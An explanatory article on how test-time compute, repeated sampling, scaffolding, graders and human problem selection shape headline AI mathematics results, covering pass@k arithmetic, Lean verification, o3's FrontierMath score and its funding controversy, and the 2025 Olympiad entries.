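# Compute, scaffolding and human setup behind headline AI mathematics results

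## What goes into a headline result besides the model

Large language models are programs trained on very large collections of text to produce more text. Since late 2024 they have gone from answering hard exam questions to settling famous open problems in mathematics, and seven results account for most of that progress. In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found new mathematical constructions, and several systems solved questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had left open. The other three results came within three months in autumn 2026. OpenAI proved that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations under an outside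 force can reach unbounded speed in finite time, and it also released 372 families of results. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis working with the company's model Claude.

Each announcement named a model, but a result also depends on the people who choose the problem, decide how long the model may work and how many attempts it gets, connect it to other software and read its output. A correct proof is correct however many attempts failed before it, but these choices affect what it shows about the system that produced it. For this reason, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI and formal mathematics, that assessments should cover the whole workflow, including the tools, resources and human interventions.

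Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a senior author of that survey, had made a similar point in July 2025 with a thought experiment, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reprints. At the Olympiad, each student works alone with pen and paper and has four and a half hours for three problems. Tao imagined a team leader who changes these conditions. The leader might give the students several days per question, rewrite the questions in a form that is easier to work with, or allow computer algebra and the internet. All six students might work on one problem together and tell each other about dead ends, or the leader might steer them away from hopeless approaches. The leader might also submit only the best of the six solutions, and quietly withdraw the team if none is good. The students still write every solution, but Tao wrote that a team that could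 not always win bronze under the normal rules might reliably win gold under some of these changes.

### Five inputs and where they enter

Tao's extra days correspond to test-time compute, the computing a trained model uses while it works on a problem. Whoever runs the model pays for this compute on every problem, whereas the developer pays for training only once. Test-time compute can go into one long chain of reasoning or into many attempts.

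Parallel sampling means running many independent attempts at the same problem. Each attempt can produce a different argument because a model picks its words partly at random. Sampling happens at the same stage as other test-time compute, but it produces many candidate answers, perhaps most of them wrong, and a person or an automated system has to sort through them.

The scaffold is the software around the model: prompts, tools, memory, loops of checking and revision, and the coordination of several agents. An agent is a model run in a loop so that it can use tools and act over many steps. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, calls the scaffold a "harness" and defines an agent as model plus harness. Designs can differ widely, even among Liu's own systems. In Rethlas, one component writes a proof and another criticises it, over repeated rounds. In Danus, several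 agents add to a shared store of verified facts. The scaffold operates from the start of a run until the system returns an answer, so two products built on the same model can perform quite differently.

Some scaffolds contain an evaluator, a program, usually written by people, that gives each candidate mathematical object a numerical score. *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) describes how AlphaEvolve uses one. The system starts with a population of short programs that each build a mathematical structure. The evaluator scores the structures, a language model rewrites the programs that did best, and the cycle repeats. People do much of the mathematical work before the run begins, because they have to turn the question into something a program can score. Liu observes that such systems work best when the objective is a computable number, and many mathematical problems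 do not have such an objective.

Problem selection covers two choices: which problems a system works on and which attempts its makers report. People make the first choice before the model starts and the second after it finishes, so a published proof shows neither. Readers therefore need the denominator, which is the number of problems or attempts that the reported successes came from. Even a published denominator can be misread. Jiang and colleagues warn against treating either 13 of 700 Erdős problems or 372 result families from about 4,000 posed problems as a success rate. Eight of the 13 were solutions already in the literature, and a family of results is not the same unit as a problem.

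Human guidance can come before a run, when people restate the problem or suggest a method, or during it, when they point out a promising approach or stop a bad one. Human filtering comes afterwards, when people discard, grade or repair a system's outputs before publication. A hint such as "try number fields" raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. Throwing away ninety failed drafts doesn't change that chance, but it raises the share of published output that is right.

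### The arithmetic of many attempts

The standard measure of what repeated attempts can achieve is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. It came out of research on code generation, according to the history in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026). Suppose a model solves a particular problem with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one succeeds, so

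pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 16 attempts give about a 28% chance of at least one success, 64 give about 73%, and 256 give more than 99%. The model is the same in each case, but more attempts cost more.

Researchers don't know in advance the probability p that a single attempt is correct, so they estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, from a finite batch. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the usual method, which is to run N attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the fraction of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one correct attempt. That fraction is 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If one of ten attempts is correct, the pass@5 estimate is 1 − 126/252, or 50%.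 Substituting the observed rate of 10% for p in the simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives 41%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

A score of this kind means little without k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. On miniF2F, a benchmark whose test set has 244 formally stated problems, Jiang and colleagues list one system at 78.2% with 128 attempts per problem and another at 80.7% with 8,192. Most people would hesitate to rank the second system higher if they saw that it had 64 times as many attempts. Many systems also search through partial proofs instead of producing whole ones, and their budgets often can't be fairly converted into a k.

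### Recognising the correct attempt

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, but to submit an answer, the system or its operators must also identify a correct attempt. Brown and colleagues distinguish coverage, the share of problems for which some attempt is right, from precision, how often one can pick out the right attempt. They sampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 competition-style problems. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. Of the methods they tried for choosing a final answer without an answer key, the one that gained most over the same range went from 40.50% to 41.41%, so these methods missed most of the added correct answers. The model is old and its scores are out of date, but the gap does not depend on its age.

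A proof checker is software, such as Lean, that checks every step of a formally written proof. With a checker, the operators can run attempts until one passes, so the 73% in the example above is the chance of ending up with a proof, provided the model writes its proofs in the checker's language. If the checker rejects a good proof on a technicality, the operators have to run another attempt. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, call such a checker an oracle verifier and note that most fields have nothing like it.

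Much mathematics is still written in ordinary prose, which Lean cannot check. For this work, systems commonly use best-of-n: they produce n attempts and submit the one that a grader, often another model, ranks highest. The method works about as well as the grader can judge the attempts. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, compares it to several students working separately, then meeting to choose the best solution and handing in only that one.

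How well is that? The calculation is easiest for a grader that accepts or rejects each attempt. Let it accept a fraction s of the correct attempts and a fraction f of the wrong ones. Of all attempts, a share ps is both correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted anyway. The fraction of accepted attempts that are correct is therefore

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Suppose 5% of attempts are correct (p), and the grader accepts 90% of correct attempts (s) and 10% of wrong ones (f). Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are correct and the grader accepts 45 of them. It also accepts 95 of the 950 wrong ones. Only about 32% of the 140 accepted attempts are correct, even though the grader judges 90% of all attempts correctly, because there are far more wrong attempts than correct ones.

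More sampling does not raise the share of accepted answers that are correct. Ten thousand attempts give 450 correct acceptances and 950 wrong ones, which is still 32% correct. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives this ceiling exactly for a system that submits one accepted attempt at random. At the rates above, at least one of 64 attempts is correct about 96% of the time, but the submitted answer is correct only about 32% of the time. A better grader helps mainly if it accepts fewer wrong answers. Raising s from 90% to 100% increases the correct share only to 34%, while cutting f from 10% to 1% increases it to 83%. On a harder problem, where p is 1%, only 8% of the answers the original grader accepts are correct. Research problems are mostly harder problems of this kind, which is a large part of why experts have had so much to read.

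In the strict sense, best-of-n takes the top-ranked attempt instead of any acceptable one. Iyengar shows that with many attempts, its success depends on how often the highest-scoring attempts are right. That rate can be higher or lower than the average over all accepted attempts, depending on whether the grader gives some wrong attempts its top scores. Adding graders is a limited remedy. In one data set that Iyengar examined, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges.

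Majority vote needs no grader, because the system submits the answer that occurs most often among many attempts. This can work even when most attempts fail. If 30% of attempts give the correct number and the other 70% scatter over dozens of different wrong numbers, the correct one wins easily. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) makes the general point that the outcome of a vote depends on how the wrong answers split, whereas pass@k does not. If only 5% of attempts find the correct answer and 20% give the same wrong one, then in 1,000 attempts the wrong answer gets about 200 votes and the correct one about 50. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that in such a case the chance of the vote producing the correct answer shrinks to zero as the number of attempts grows.

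A majority vote can miss a correct answer that a model has produced. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) took 16 responses per question from three models. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, although the correct answer was among the responses in 87.7% of cases. Voting also requires answers that can be counted, which is a more important limit for research because two correct proofs of a theorem may share hardly a sentence. The method therefore suits benchmarks with numerical answers and is of little use for proofs.

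### Attempts that fail together

The pass@k formula assumes independent attempts with a known p, and separate runs of one model on a single problem come fairly close to that. The formula overestimates success when p is an average over problems of unequal difficulty. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a set 4% of the time and the other half never. Its average is 2%, which the formula converts to 73% after 64 attempts. The real figure is about 46%, because more attempts don't help with the half that the model cannot solve. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average problem in the MATH benchmark 27% of the time, which would imply 96% coverage after ten tries if all problems were equally hard. Coverage calculated from each problem's own solve rate was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

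Attempts by one model share the gaps in its training. Switching models may not add much variety either, since Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the problem-by-problem solve rates of two models from different companies. Shared errors also make voting less effective. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for this, in which the vote of n voters settles only as sharply as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters, where γ measures how strongly the voters' errors go together. With γ = 0.1, 64 voters are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and no number of voters is equivalent to more than ten.

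Some scaffolds deliberately link attempts by letting agents read one another's partial results. Useful lemmas and mistakes then both reach every agent. Pass@k does not apply to such a system, and the number of agents measures only effort.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. A comparatively small program called the kernel does the checking. When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports. This is a much stronger assurance than a model grader or human referee can offer. However, an author can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", which Lean then treats as an axiom, so a careful reader has Lean list the axioms behind a theorem and checks that only the three standard ones appear. The Lean Language Reference's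 *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with deliberately misleading ones and recommends a tool called comparator for them. A trusted person writes the theorem statement separately, and comparator confirms that the submitted proof has exactly that statement as its conclusion, then runs the proof through several independently written kernels.

People still have to check that a statement written in Lean means what was intended. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) calls a verified proof of a flawed statement mathematically meaningless. Translation errors are easy to miss. For whole numbers from zero upwards, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0, and it also assigns the value 0 to division by zero, so a formula that looks right on the page can have a different meaning in Lean. Worse, a translator may write contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. *Faults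 in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports an example of this in an early version of a published benchmark. Its automatic checks found 398 faults that a computer could confirm, such as statements with counterexamples, across about 10,000 formal problems, counting overlapping versions of the same benchmarks.

Still, Lean removes much more work than it leaves. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines, and nobody has to read them to know that it holds. Someone does have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, and for a famous conjecture, many people are able and willing to do so. An obscure lemma in a new area may have very few such readers. The kernel's check also doesn't show who chose the theorem, what the search cost or how many attempts failed.

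### Success per attempt, success per problem, cost per result

An invented example shows how much the usual figures can differ. A laboratory picks 50 open problems and runs 40 attempts at each, 2,000 in all, at $10 per attempt. Thirty attempts are correct, all on the same five problems. A model grader sends 20 write-ups to mathematicians, including one correct write-up for each of those five problems. The mathematicians charge $500 per write-up, reject 15 and confirm five. Two of the five turn out to repeat results from old papers, and the laboratory publishes the other three.

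The success rate is 1.5% per attempt (30 in 2,000) and 10% per problem (5 in 50). Applying the pass@k formula to the 1.5% average would have predicted about 45% per problem; the actual rate is lower because of the clustering described in the previous section. The laboratory spent $20,000 on computing and $10,000 on readers, so each published result cost $10,000, a thousand times the computing cost of one attempt. A press release could accurately report any of these figures, but an outsider could not work out any of them from the three published proofs alone.

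The cost per result can also differ greatly between systems with similar scores. In October 2026, five systems attempted the same ten problems in the third round of First Proof, a test built on research problems with unpublished solutions. By the referees' pass mark, a system called ProofCouncil solved nine in a run that cost $1,888, or roughly $210 per solved problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, called once per problem, solved seven for $36, or roughly $5 each. Jiang and colleagues caution that the runs differed in models and tools as well as scaffolding, so the $1,852 difference can't be attributed to scaffolding alone. It may be closer to the cost of solving two more problems, since the last few problems tend to account for most of the money spent on a headline result.

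## o3's 25% on FrontierMath, December 2024

The earliest of the seven results is a benchmark score, and people outside OpenAI still do not know how many attempts or how much compute went into it. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, where earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the benchmark, tested o3 when it went on sale four months later and got about 10%. By then, the mathematicians who wrote the problems had also learned that OpenAI had paid for them and had most of the answers.

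### The problems and how a program marks them

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 with unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch added a fourth tier of research-level problems in 2025. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch's page on the original version of the benchmark, estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours and that the hardest take days. Some problems need heavy computation in number theory or analysis, while others concern abstract questions in algebraic geometry or category theory.

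The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often an integer or a symbolic expression. A program checks only the answer, not the model's reasoning, and gives one point if it is right and zero otherwise. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Greg Burnham points out that the answers are typically large integers or complicated symbolic numbers, so random guessing scores about zero.

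A model can still reach the right number without proving much. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the Tier 4 problems, judged later models' solutions to them valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and what outsiders inferred

Mark Chen, a senior OpenAI researcher, gave the score during a livestream. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes him as saying "in aggressive test-time compute settings, we're able to get over 25%". OpenAI's published results also included a lower score for o3, close to the 10% that Epoch later found. The company did not explain the difference between the two scores. It did not disclose the number of attempts, any limit on reasoning length, the cost, or whether a vote or a grader had picked the final answers. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's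 lead mathematician, wrote a few months later that Epoch did not know either. He guessed that it was some mixture of extreme computing, tools, scaffolding and majority vote.

One reason to suspect that o3's score came from a majority vote is that OpenAI reported such votes elsewhere. OpenAI (2025) used shading to mark majority votes over 64 samples in a chart comparing o3-mini, a smaller model, with its predecessor o1 on a contest with whole-number answers. Majority voting would also have worked on FrontierMath's short answers.

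Another clue comes from o3's results on ARC-AGI, a test made up of visual puzzles that most people find easy. OpenAI presented these results on the same day, and the test's organisers published the settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes two runs on 100 private puzzles, with sample sizes that OpenAI chose. o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples (attempts) per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which used about 172 times the computing. At the prices ARC Prize later applied, the cost per puzzle rose from $26 to $4,560. Dividing the published totals by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per sample in both runs. The extra computing therefore went into more attempts of about the same length.

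OpenAI may have done the same on FrontierMath, but this is only an inference from another test. At $4,560 for each of 180 problems, the run would have cost about $820,000. Some evidence on o3-mini points the other way. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath "on the first attempt" when it could use Python, which suggests one long run per problem. Glazer read the reasoning from that run. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by David Matolcsi, Glazer said that the model had drastically longer to reason than ordinary users could give it, and that it often used the time to catch and correct its own mistakes. "Aggressive" settings could mean many attempts, very long attempts or both.

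### Why the released model scored 10%

Epoch AI published its result for the released o3 on 18 April 2025, two days after the launch. There had already been a similar gap for o3-mini, which scored 11% in Epoch's test at its highest reasoning setting, about a third of OpenAI's figure. Epoch said such differences could arise if OpenAI had used a stronger scaffold, more test-time compute or a different set of problems. For o3, the model itself may also have changed.

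OpenAI confirmed to the ARC-AGI organisers that the released o3 was different from the December version. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the product did not offer the level of test-time compute used in December. The Decoder reported that the released model was also smaller and had a different architecture. On the 100 private ARC puzzles, it scored 53% at its medium setting, compared with 75.7% for the December version with six samples. Part of that drop may come from training, because OpenAI had trained the December version on ARC puzzles and said it had not directly trained the released one on them.

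Even so, a change of model may not be the main cause of the gap on FrontierMath. OpenAI's lower December score was already near 10%. If both December scores came from the same model and the same problems, as seems likely, the settings alone more than doubled the result. The o3-mini gap also fits this explanation, since OpenAI published its 32% score in the same post that released the model.

The change of problems probably explains less. Epoch thought that OpenAI had used a November 2024 set of 180 problems, whereas its own test used 290. A score of 25% on the smaller set is 45 problems. If the larger set contained all 180, and o3 solved the same 45 but none of the 110 new ones, it would still have scored 15.5%. For the change of problems alone to lower the score to 10%, Epoch would also have had to drop many of the problems that o3 could solve.

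The scaffold's effect is harder to assess. Access to Python cannot be the whole difference, because Epoch's scaffold also lets a model write and run code. But Epoch set a tighter limit on reasoning, about 100,000 tokens per problem until November 2025, when it raised this to a million. Burnham tried the higher limit on OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5, and its score rose from 25% to 29%. GPT-5 had hit the old limit on only 3% of problems, though, so a system set up to reason for much longer could have lost more under that limit.

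Burnham's experiments also show how much repeated attempts can add on this benchmark. He ran GPT-5 32 times on the 290 problems:

| Attempts allowed per problem | Problems solved at least once | Share of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% |
| 2 | 101 | 35% |
| 4 | 114 | 39% |
| 8 | 123 | 43% |
| 16 | 130 | 45% |
| 32 | 134 | 46% |

Each doubling added less than the one before. Burnham then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no run had solved, and it solved none of them. In total, 32 attempts multiplied the score by 1.6, even with an answer key to pick out the correct attempt, which voting lacks. Going from 10% to 25% means multiplying by 2.5. A weaker model may gain proportionally more from repetition, but these figures make it doubtful that voting alone produced the December score. Longer reasoning probably accounted for a good part of the increase.

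### OpenAI's access to the answers

OpenAI's involvement in FrontierMath became public on the day it announced o3. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions for all except a planned holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

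Epoch also needed permission to disclose who was paying, which it requested before the benchmark's launch in November and received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, it did not explain that OpenAI could see the solutions. Many of the contributing mathematicians had not known that an AI company was sponsoring their work.

The simplest suspicion was that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not, and several critics asked why nobody had put this in writing. Others worried that a company could keep such a promise and still use benchmark scores to decide which experimental models to develop further. Over many such decisions, the score rises faster than general ability, even if no model ever sees an answer. Meanwhile, supporters of the result treated the benchmark as beyond suspicion. In *o3, Oh My*, thezvi quoted a thread that described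 FrontierMath as "strongly guaranteed uncontaminated".

Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with contributors, and it defended the partnership as a way to pay for an expensive benchmark. Glazer personally thought the score was legitimate, but he said that Epoch could not vouch for it before running an independent test. The holdout was supposed to make that test possible, but Epoch was still finishing it in January 2025, so it could not have served as a check on the December announcement.

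No holdout score for o3 seems to have been published since. The closest evidence comes from later OpenAI models on Tier 4. OpenAI has the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems there, and Epoch withholds the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of them were among the withheld 20. GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 10 of the 20 withheld problems (50%) and 5 of the other 28 (18%). Epoch found no evidence of overfitting.

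A model that had memorised solutions should do better on the problems its developer can see, but these models did worse on them. The difference is large enough to suggest that the withheld problems happen to be easier, which could hide a small advantage on the visible ones. Scores for another company's model on the same two groups would settle whether the withheld problems are easier. Tier 4 did not exist in 2024, so these results do not test o3 directly. The best evidence about o3 is probably the December gap, because a model that had memorised the answers should not have needed aggressive settings to produce them.

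### Scores since 2024

Later models passed 25% under settings that Epoch controlled. The table gives scores on the first three tiers.

| Model | Tester and settings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3, December 2024 version | OpenAI, "aggressive" test-time compute | 25.2% |
| o3-mini, early 2025 | OpenAI, Python, first attempt | over 32% |
| o3-mini, early 2025 | Epoch AI, own scaffold | 11% |
| o3 as released, April 2025 | Epoch AI, own scaffold | about 10% |
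| GPT-5, October 2025 | Epoch AI, one attempt, 100,000 tokens | 25% |
| GPT-5, October 2025 | Epoch AI, one attempt, a million tokens | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025 | Epoch AI, own scaffold | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5, mid-2026 | Epoch AI, own scaffold, maximum reasoning effort | 87% |

The Fable 5 score comes from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, which also gives the model 88% on Tier 4, where GPT-5.5 reached about 75%. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on Tier 4, equivalent to missing a single problem. Like the original o3 score, the Astra figure comes from the developer, but Epoch AI's results also show an improvement. In September 2026 Epoch's *AI in math* listed Astra's score on its combined index of mathematics benchmarks as a new record.

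The 2026 scores are for a corrected benchmark. Epoch had originally estimated that 7% of problems contained errors, but in 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the version released that June, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. Some correct answers had presumably been marked wrong, so o3's original score may be too low a measure of what it could solve. If a third of the problems gave no credit for correct answers, 25% of the whole set would be about 38% of the sound problems. The errors may also help explain why GPT-5's score levelled off below 50% however many attempts Burnham gave it.

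The December score of 25% was misleading about the o3 that customers could buy in April 2025, which solved a tenth of such problems. By October, however, a model on general sale reached 25% in one ordinary attempt, on Epoch's scaffold and under its old token limit. OpenAI had used heavy computing to demonstrate that level of performance roughly ten months before customers could buy it. Someone who dismissed the December score after Epoch's test would have underestimated how quickly the other scores in the table would follow.

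It was less clear how well the score reflected general mathematical ability. Glazer had told Matolcsi that he expected a model with 25% on FrontierMath to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Matolcsi, a former Olympiad silver medallist, described trying o3-mini on contest problems that require proofs. As far as he knew, it could not solve any recent Olympiad problem, and he thought it did somewhat worse than he had in ninth grade. He was using the ordinary chat product, without the long reasoning behind OpenAI's 32%, and conceded that this could explain part of the difference, but he put more weight on the problem format. In his experience setting contests, it is surprisingly hard to write a problem that has a number as its answer and still requires an original idea. He recommended that benchmarks require proofs,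 even though they are harder to grade.

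## The gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad requires complete proofs, unlike FrontierMath. The first AI systems to do well in it were two from Google DeepMind, which in July 2024 solved four of the six problems between them and scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, solved three, and AlphaGeometry 2, which uses a special-purpose language for plane geometry, solved the other. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that experts had to translate the problems into these languages and the proofs back out of them, and that the computing took two to three days, compared with the nine hours students get in total.

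The hardest problem AlphaProof solved that year was Problem 6, which almost no student solved. According to Epoch AI, a student would prove general facts about the function in the problem and build on them, whereas AlphaProof applied the given property repeatedly until it had a long case-by-case proof. It failed on the two combinatorics problems, which did not seem to allow that approach.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported solving five problems for 35 points, exactly the score needed for gold that year. Their language models read the original problems and wrote their solutions in ordinary prose within the students' time limits. ByteDance and the start-up Harmonic entered systems that still used Lean. Within days, two researchers also reported solving the same five problems with a model that anyone could pay to use.

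### Points and medals

Each country sends up to six students. They attempt three problems on each of two days, usually one easy, one medium and one hard. Graders award up to 7 points per problem and give partial credit sparingly. Some problems ask for a number or a formula, but a correct answer without a proof earns at most one point.

The medal cut-offs depend on how that year's students did. Under the rule quoted in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026), at most half the contestants receive medals, unless two-thirds of the jury agree to more, and the ratio of gold to silver to bronze is roughly 1:2:3. About one contestant in twelve therefore wins gold. In 2025, gold required 35 points, or five complete solutions, but four complete solutions had been enough in three of the previous ten contests.

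The OpenAI and Google entries each received full marks on five problems and no points on Problem 6, so one point fewer would have meant silver instead of gold.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI announced its result right after the closing ceremony. Alexander Wei, one of its researchers, wrote that an experimental model had worked under the students' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet access. OpenAI also said that it had used only general-purpose techniques and had not built the model for the Olympiad, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the most impressive part. OpenAI had three former Olympiad medallists grade the proofs.

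The company published the proofs but not the prompts, and its announcement did not give the cost, the number of attempts or how it chose which proofs to submit. Readers can infer little about these from a time limit. A system that follows 1,000 lines of reasoning in parallel for four and a half hours does 4,500 hours of work, or about six months of nonstop work.

Google DeepMind disclosed more about its method. It used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before answering. In their announcement, Luong and Lockhart call this parallel thinking but do not say how many solutions the model explored. The team trained this version further on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, gave it a curated corpus of good solutions to mathematics problems, and included general hints on approaching Olympiad problems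 in its instructions. Luong and Lockhart do not say whether the model used the corpus during training, during the exam or both.

Google sent its solutions to the Olympiad's coordinators, who mark the students' work, and waited until the following Monday to announce the result. It soon sold subscribers a different version of Deep Think from the one that had taken the exam, so the public could not test the system that produced the result, as had also been the case with o3 in December 2024.

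### ByteDance and Harmonic

ByteDance's entry resembled Google's 2024 entry. *Seed-Prover* (2025), by the company's Seed research team, gives by far the most detailed account of any entry's search. Human experts translated the problems into Lean. When a problem asked for a value, another ByteDance model first proposed candidate answers, because the formal statement to be proved has to include the answer. A separate geometry program solved Problem 2 in two seconds after people had formulated the problem for it.

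The other problems went to Seed-Prover, a language model trained to write Lean proofs. It has three settings:

- In the light setting, the model makes 8 to 16 attempts and revises each one up to 8 to 16 times, using Lean's error messages and its own summaries. This amounts to between 64 and 256 complete proofs and takes one to two hours.
- In the medium setting, the system also picks out difficult lemmas (intermediate results) that the main proof needs and works on each of them separately.
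- In the heavy setting, the system starts with about 5,000 conjectures about the problem and tries to prove or disprove every one. After days of computing it has several thousand proved facts, and it passes a few hundred of the most promising to the medium setting for the final proof.

Revision can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs. The light setting was enough to solve one problem from the 2022 Olympiad, whereas the same model without revision needed a budget of 8,192 attempts, at least 32 times as many. In the heavy setting, however, the system would write between 320,000 and 1.28 million proofs before returning to the original problem if each of the 5,000 conjectures used the full light budget.

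The medium setting was enough for Problem 5, but Problems 1, 3 and 4 needed the heavy one. The proof of Problem 1 arrived after the organisers' deadline of 18 July, two days after the students' second exam. ByteDance therefore scored 30 points in the contest, enough for silver, from four complete solutions and two points of partial credit. With the late proof, which took extra computing, it would have scored 35, enough for gold. The abstract of *Seed-Prover* gives only the total of five problems solved out of six, while its results table separates the four solved by the deadline from the late one.

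Harmonic's system, Aristotle, also produced Lean proofs of the same five problems. *Aristotle* (2025), the paper on that system, contrasts it with Seed-Prover, which writes a whole proof and repairs it until Lean accepts it. Aristotle searches for a proof one step at a time, guided by a model that reasons in ordinary language. Both systems use a separate program for geometry, break problems into lemmas and reuse the lemmas they have proved.

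### What public models could do

MathArena, an academic project, tests models on new competition problems as soon as they appear, so that the solutions cannot already be in the training data. *MathArena* (2025) argues that widely used older tests lack this protection and reports strong signs that models had been trained on one of them. For the 2025 Olympiad, the project used best-of-n selection, in which the model wrote 32 solutions to a problem and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament. Human graders marked the winner.

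MathArena repeated this procedure four times per problem, producing 128 solutions per problem and 768 across all six problems, with 31 comparisons in every tournament. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model then available, got 31.6% of the marks, or about 13 points out of 42, too few for a bronze medal. Grok-4 got 21.4%, or 9 points. GPT-5, released after the contest, later got 38.1%, or 16 points.

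Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, reported five solved problems with the same Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had not trained the model further, and they switched off web search, code and all other tools. Their scaffold consists of prompts and a loop:

1. The model writes a solution, under instructions that put rigour above reaching an answer.
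2. It reviews its own work and tries to improve it.
3. The same model, now with a grader's prompt, checks the solution line by line and lists critical errors and gaps in the justification.
4. In an optional step, the model goes through this list and removes mistaken complaints.
5. The model revises the solution, which then goes back to the grader.

The scaffold accepts a solution only after it has passed the check five times, and rejects it if serious problems keep turning up.

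Huang and Yang point to Gemini 2.5 Pro's limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens per call to explain why the loop works so much better than MathArena's method of choosing from 32 drafts. They found that the model almost always used up this budget on its first draft, and they think it is too small for a typical Olympiad problem. If so, nearly all of the 32 drafts will be unfinished or wrong, and the tournament has nothing good to choose from. The loop instead passes a partly correct solution to a new call with a new budget.

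The five checks also help, although it is hard to say how much. If each check independently accepted 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, five in a row would accept 59% of the correct proofs and only one in 100,000 of the wrong ones. But a model may overlook the same error every time. If it does so for 5% of wrong proofs, any number of checks will still accept at least 5% of them. Huang and Yang had the impression that their grader seldom missed critical errors and that repeated checks would very likely catch the few it did miss, but they did not measure its error rates.

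The difference between 13 and 35 points overstates the effect of the scaffold. MathArena averaged the scores of four answers per problem, while Huang and Yang ran their loop "some number of times" and counted a problem as solved if any run produced a correct proof. They would count a problem that took twenty runs, whereas one success in four would earn only a quarter of the marks from MathArena. The paper doesn't report the number of runs or their cost, so it is unclear how much more computing, if any, the 35 points took.

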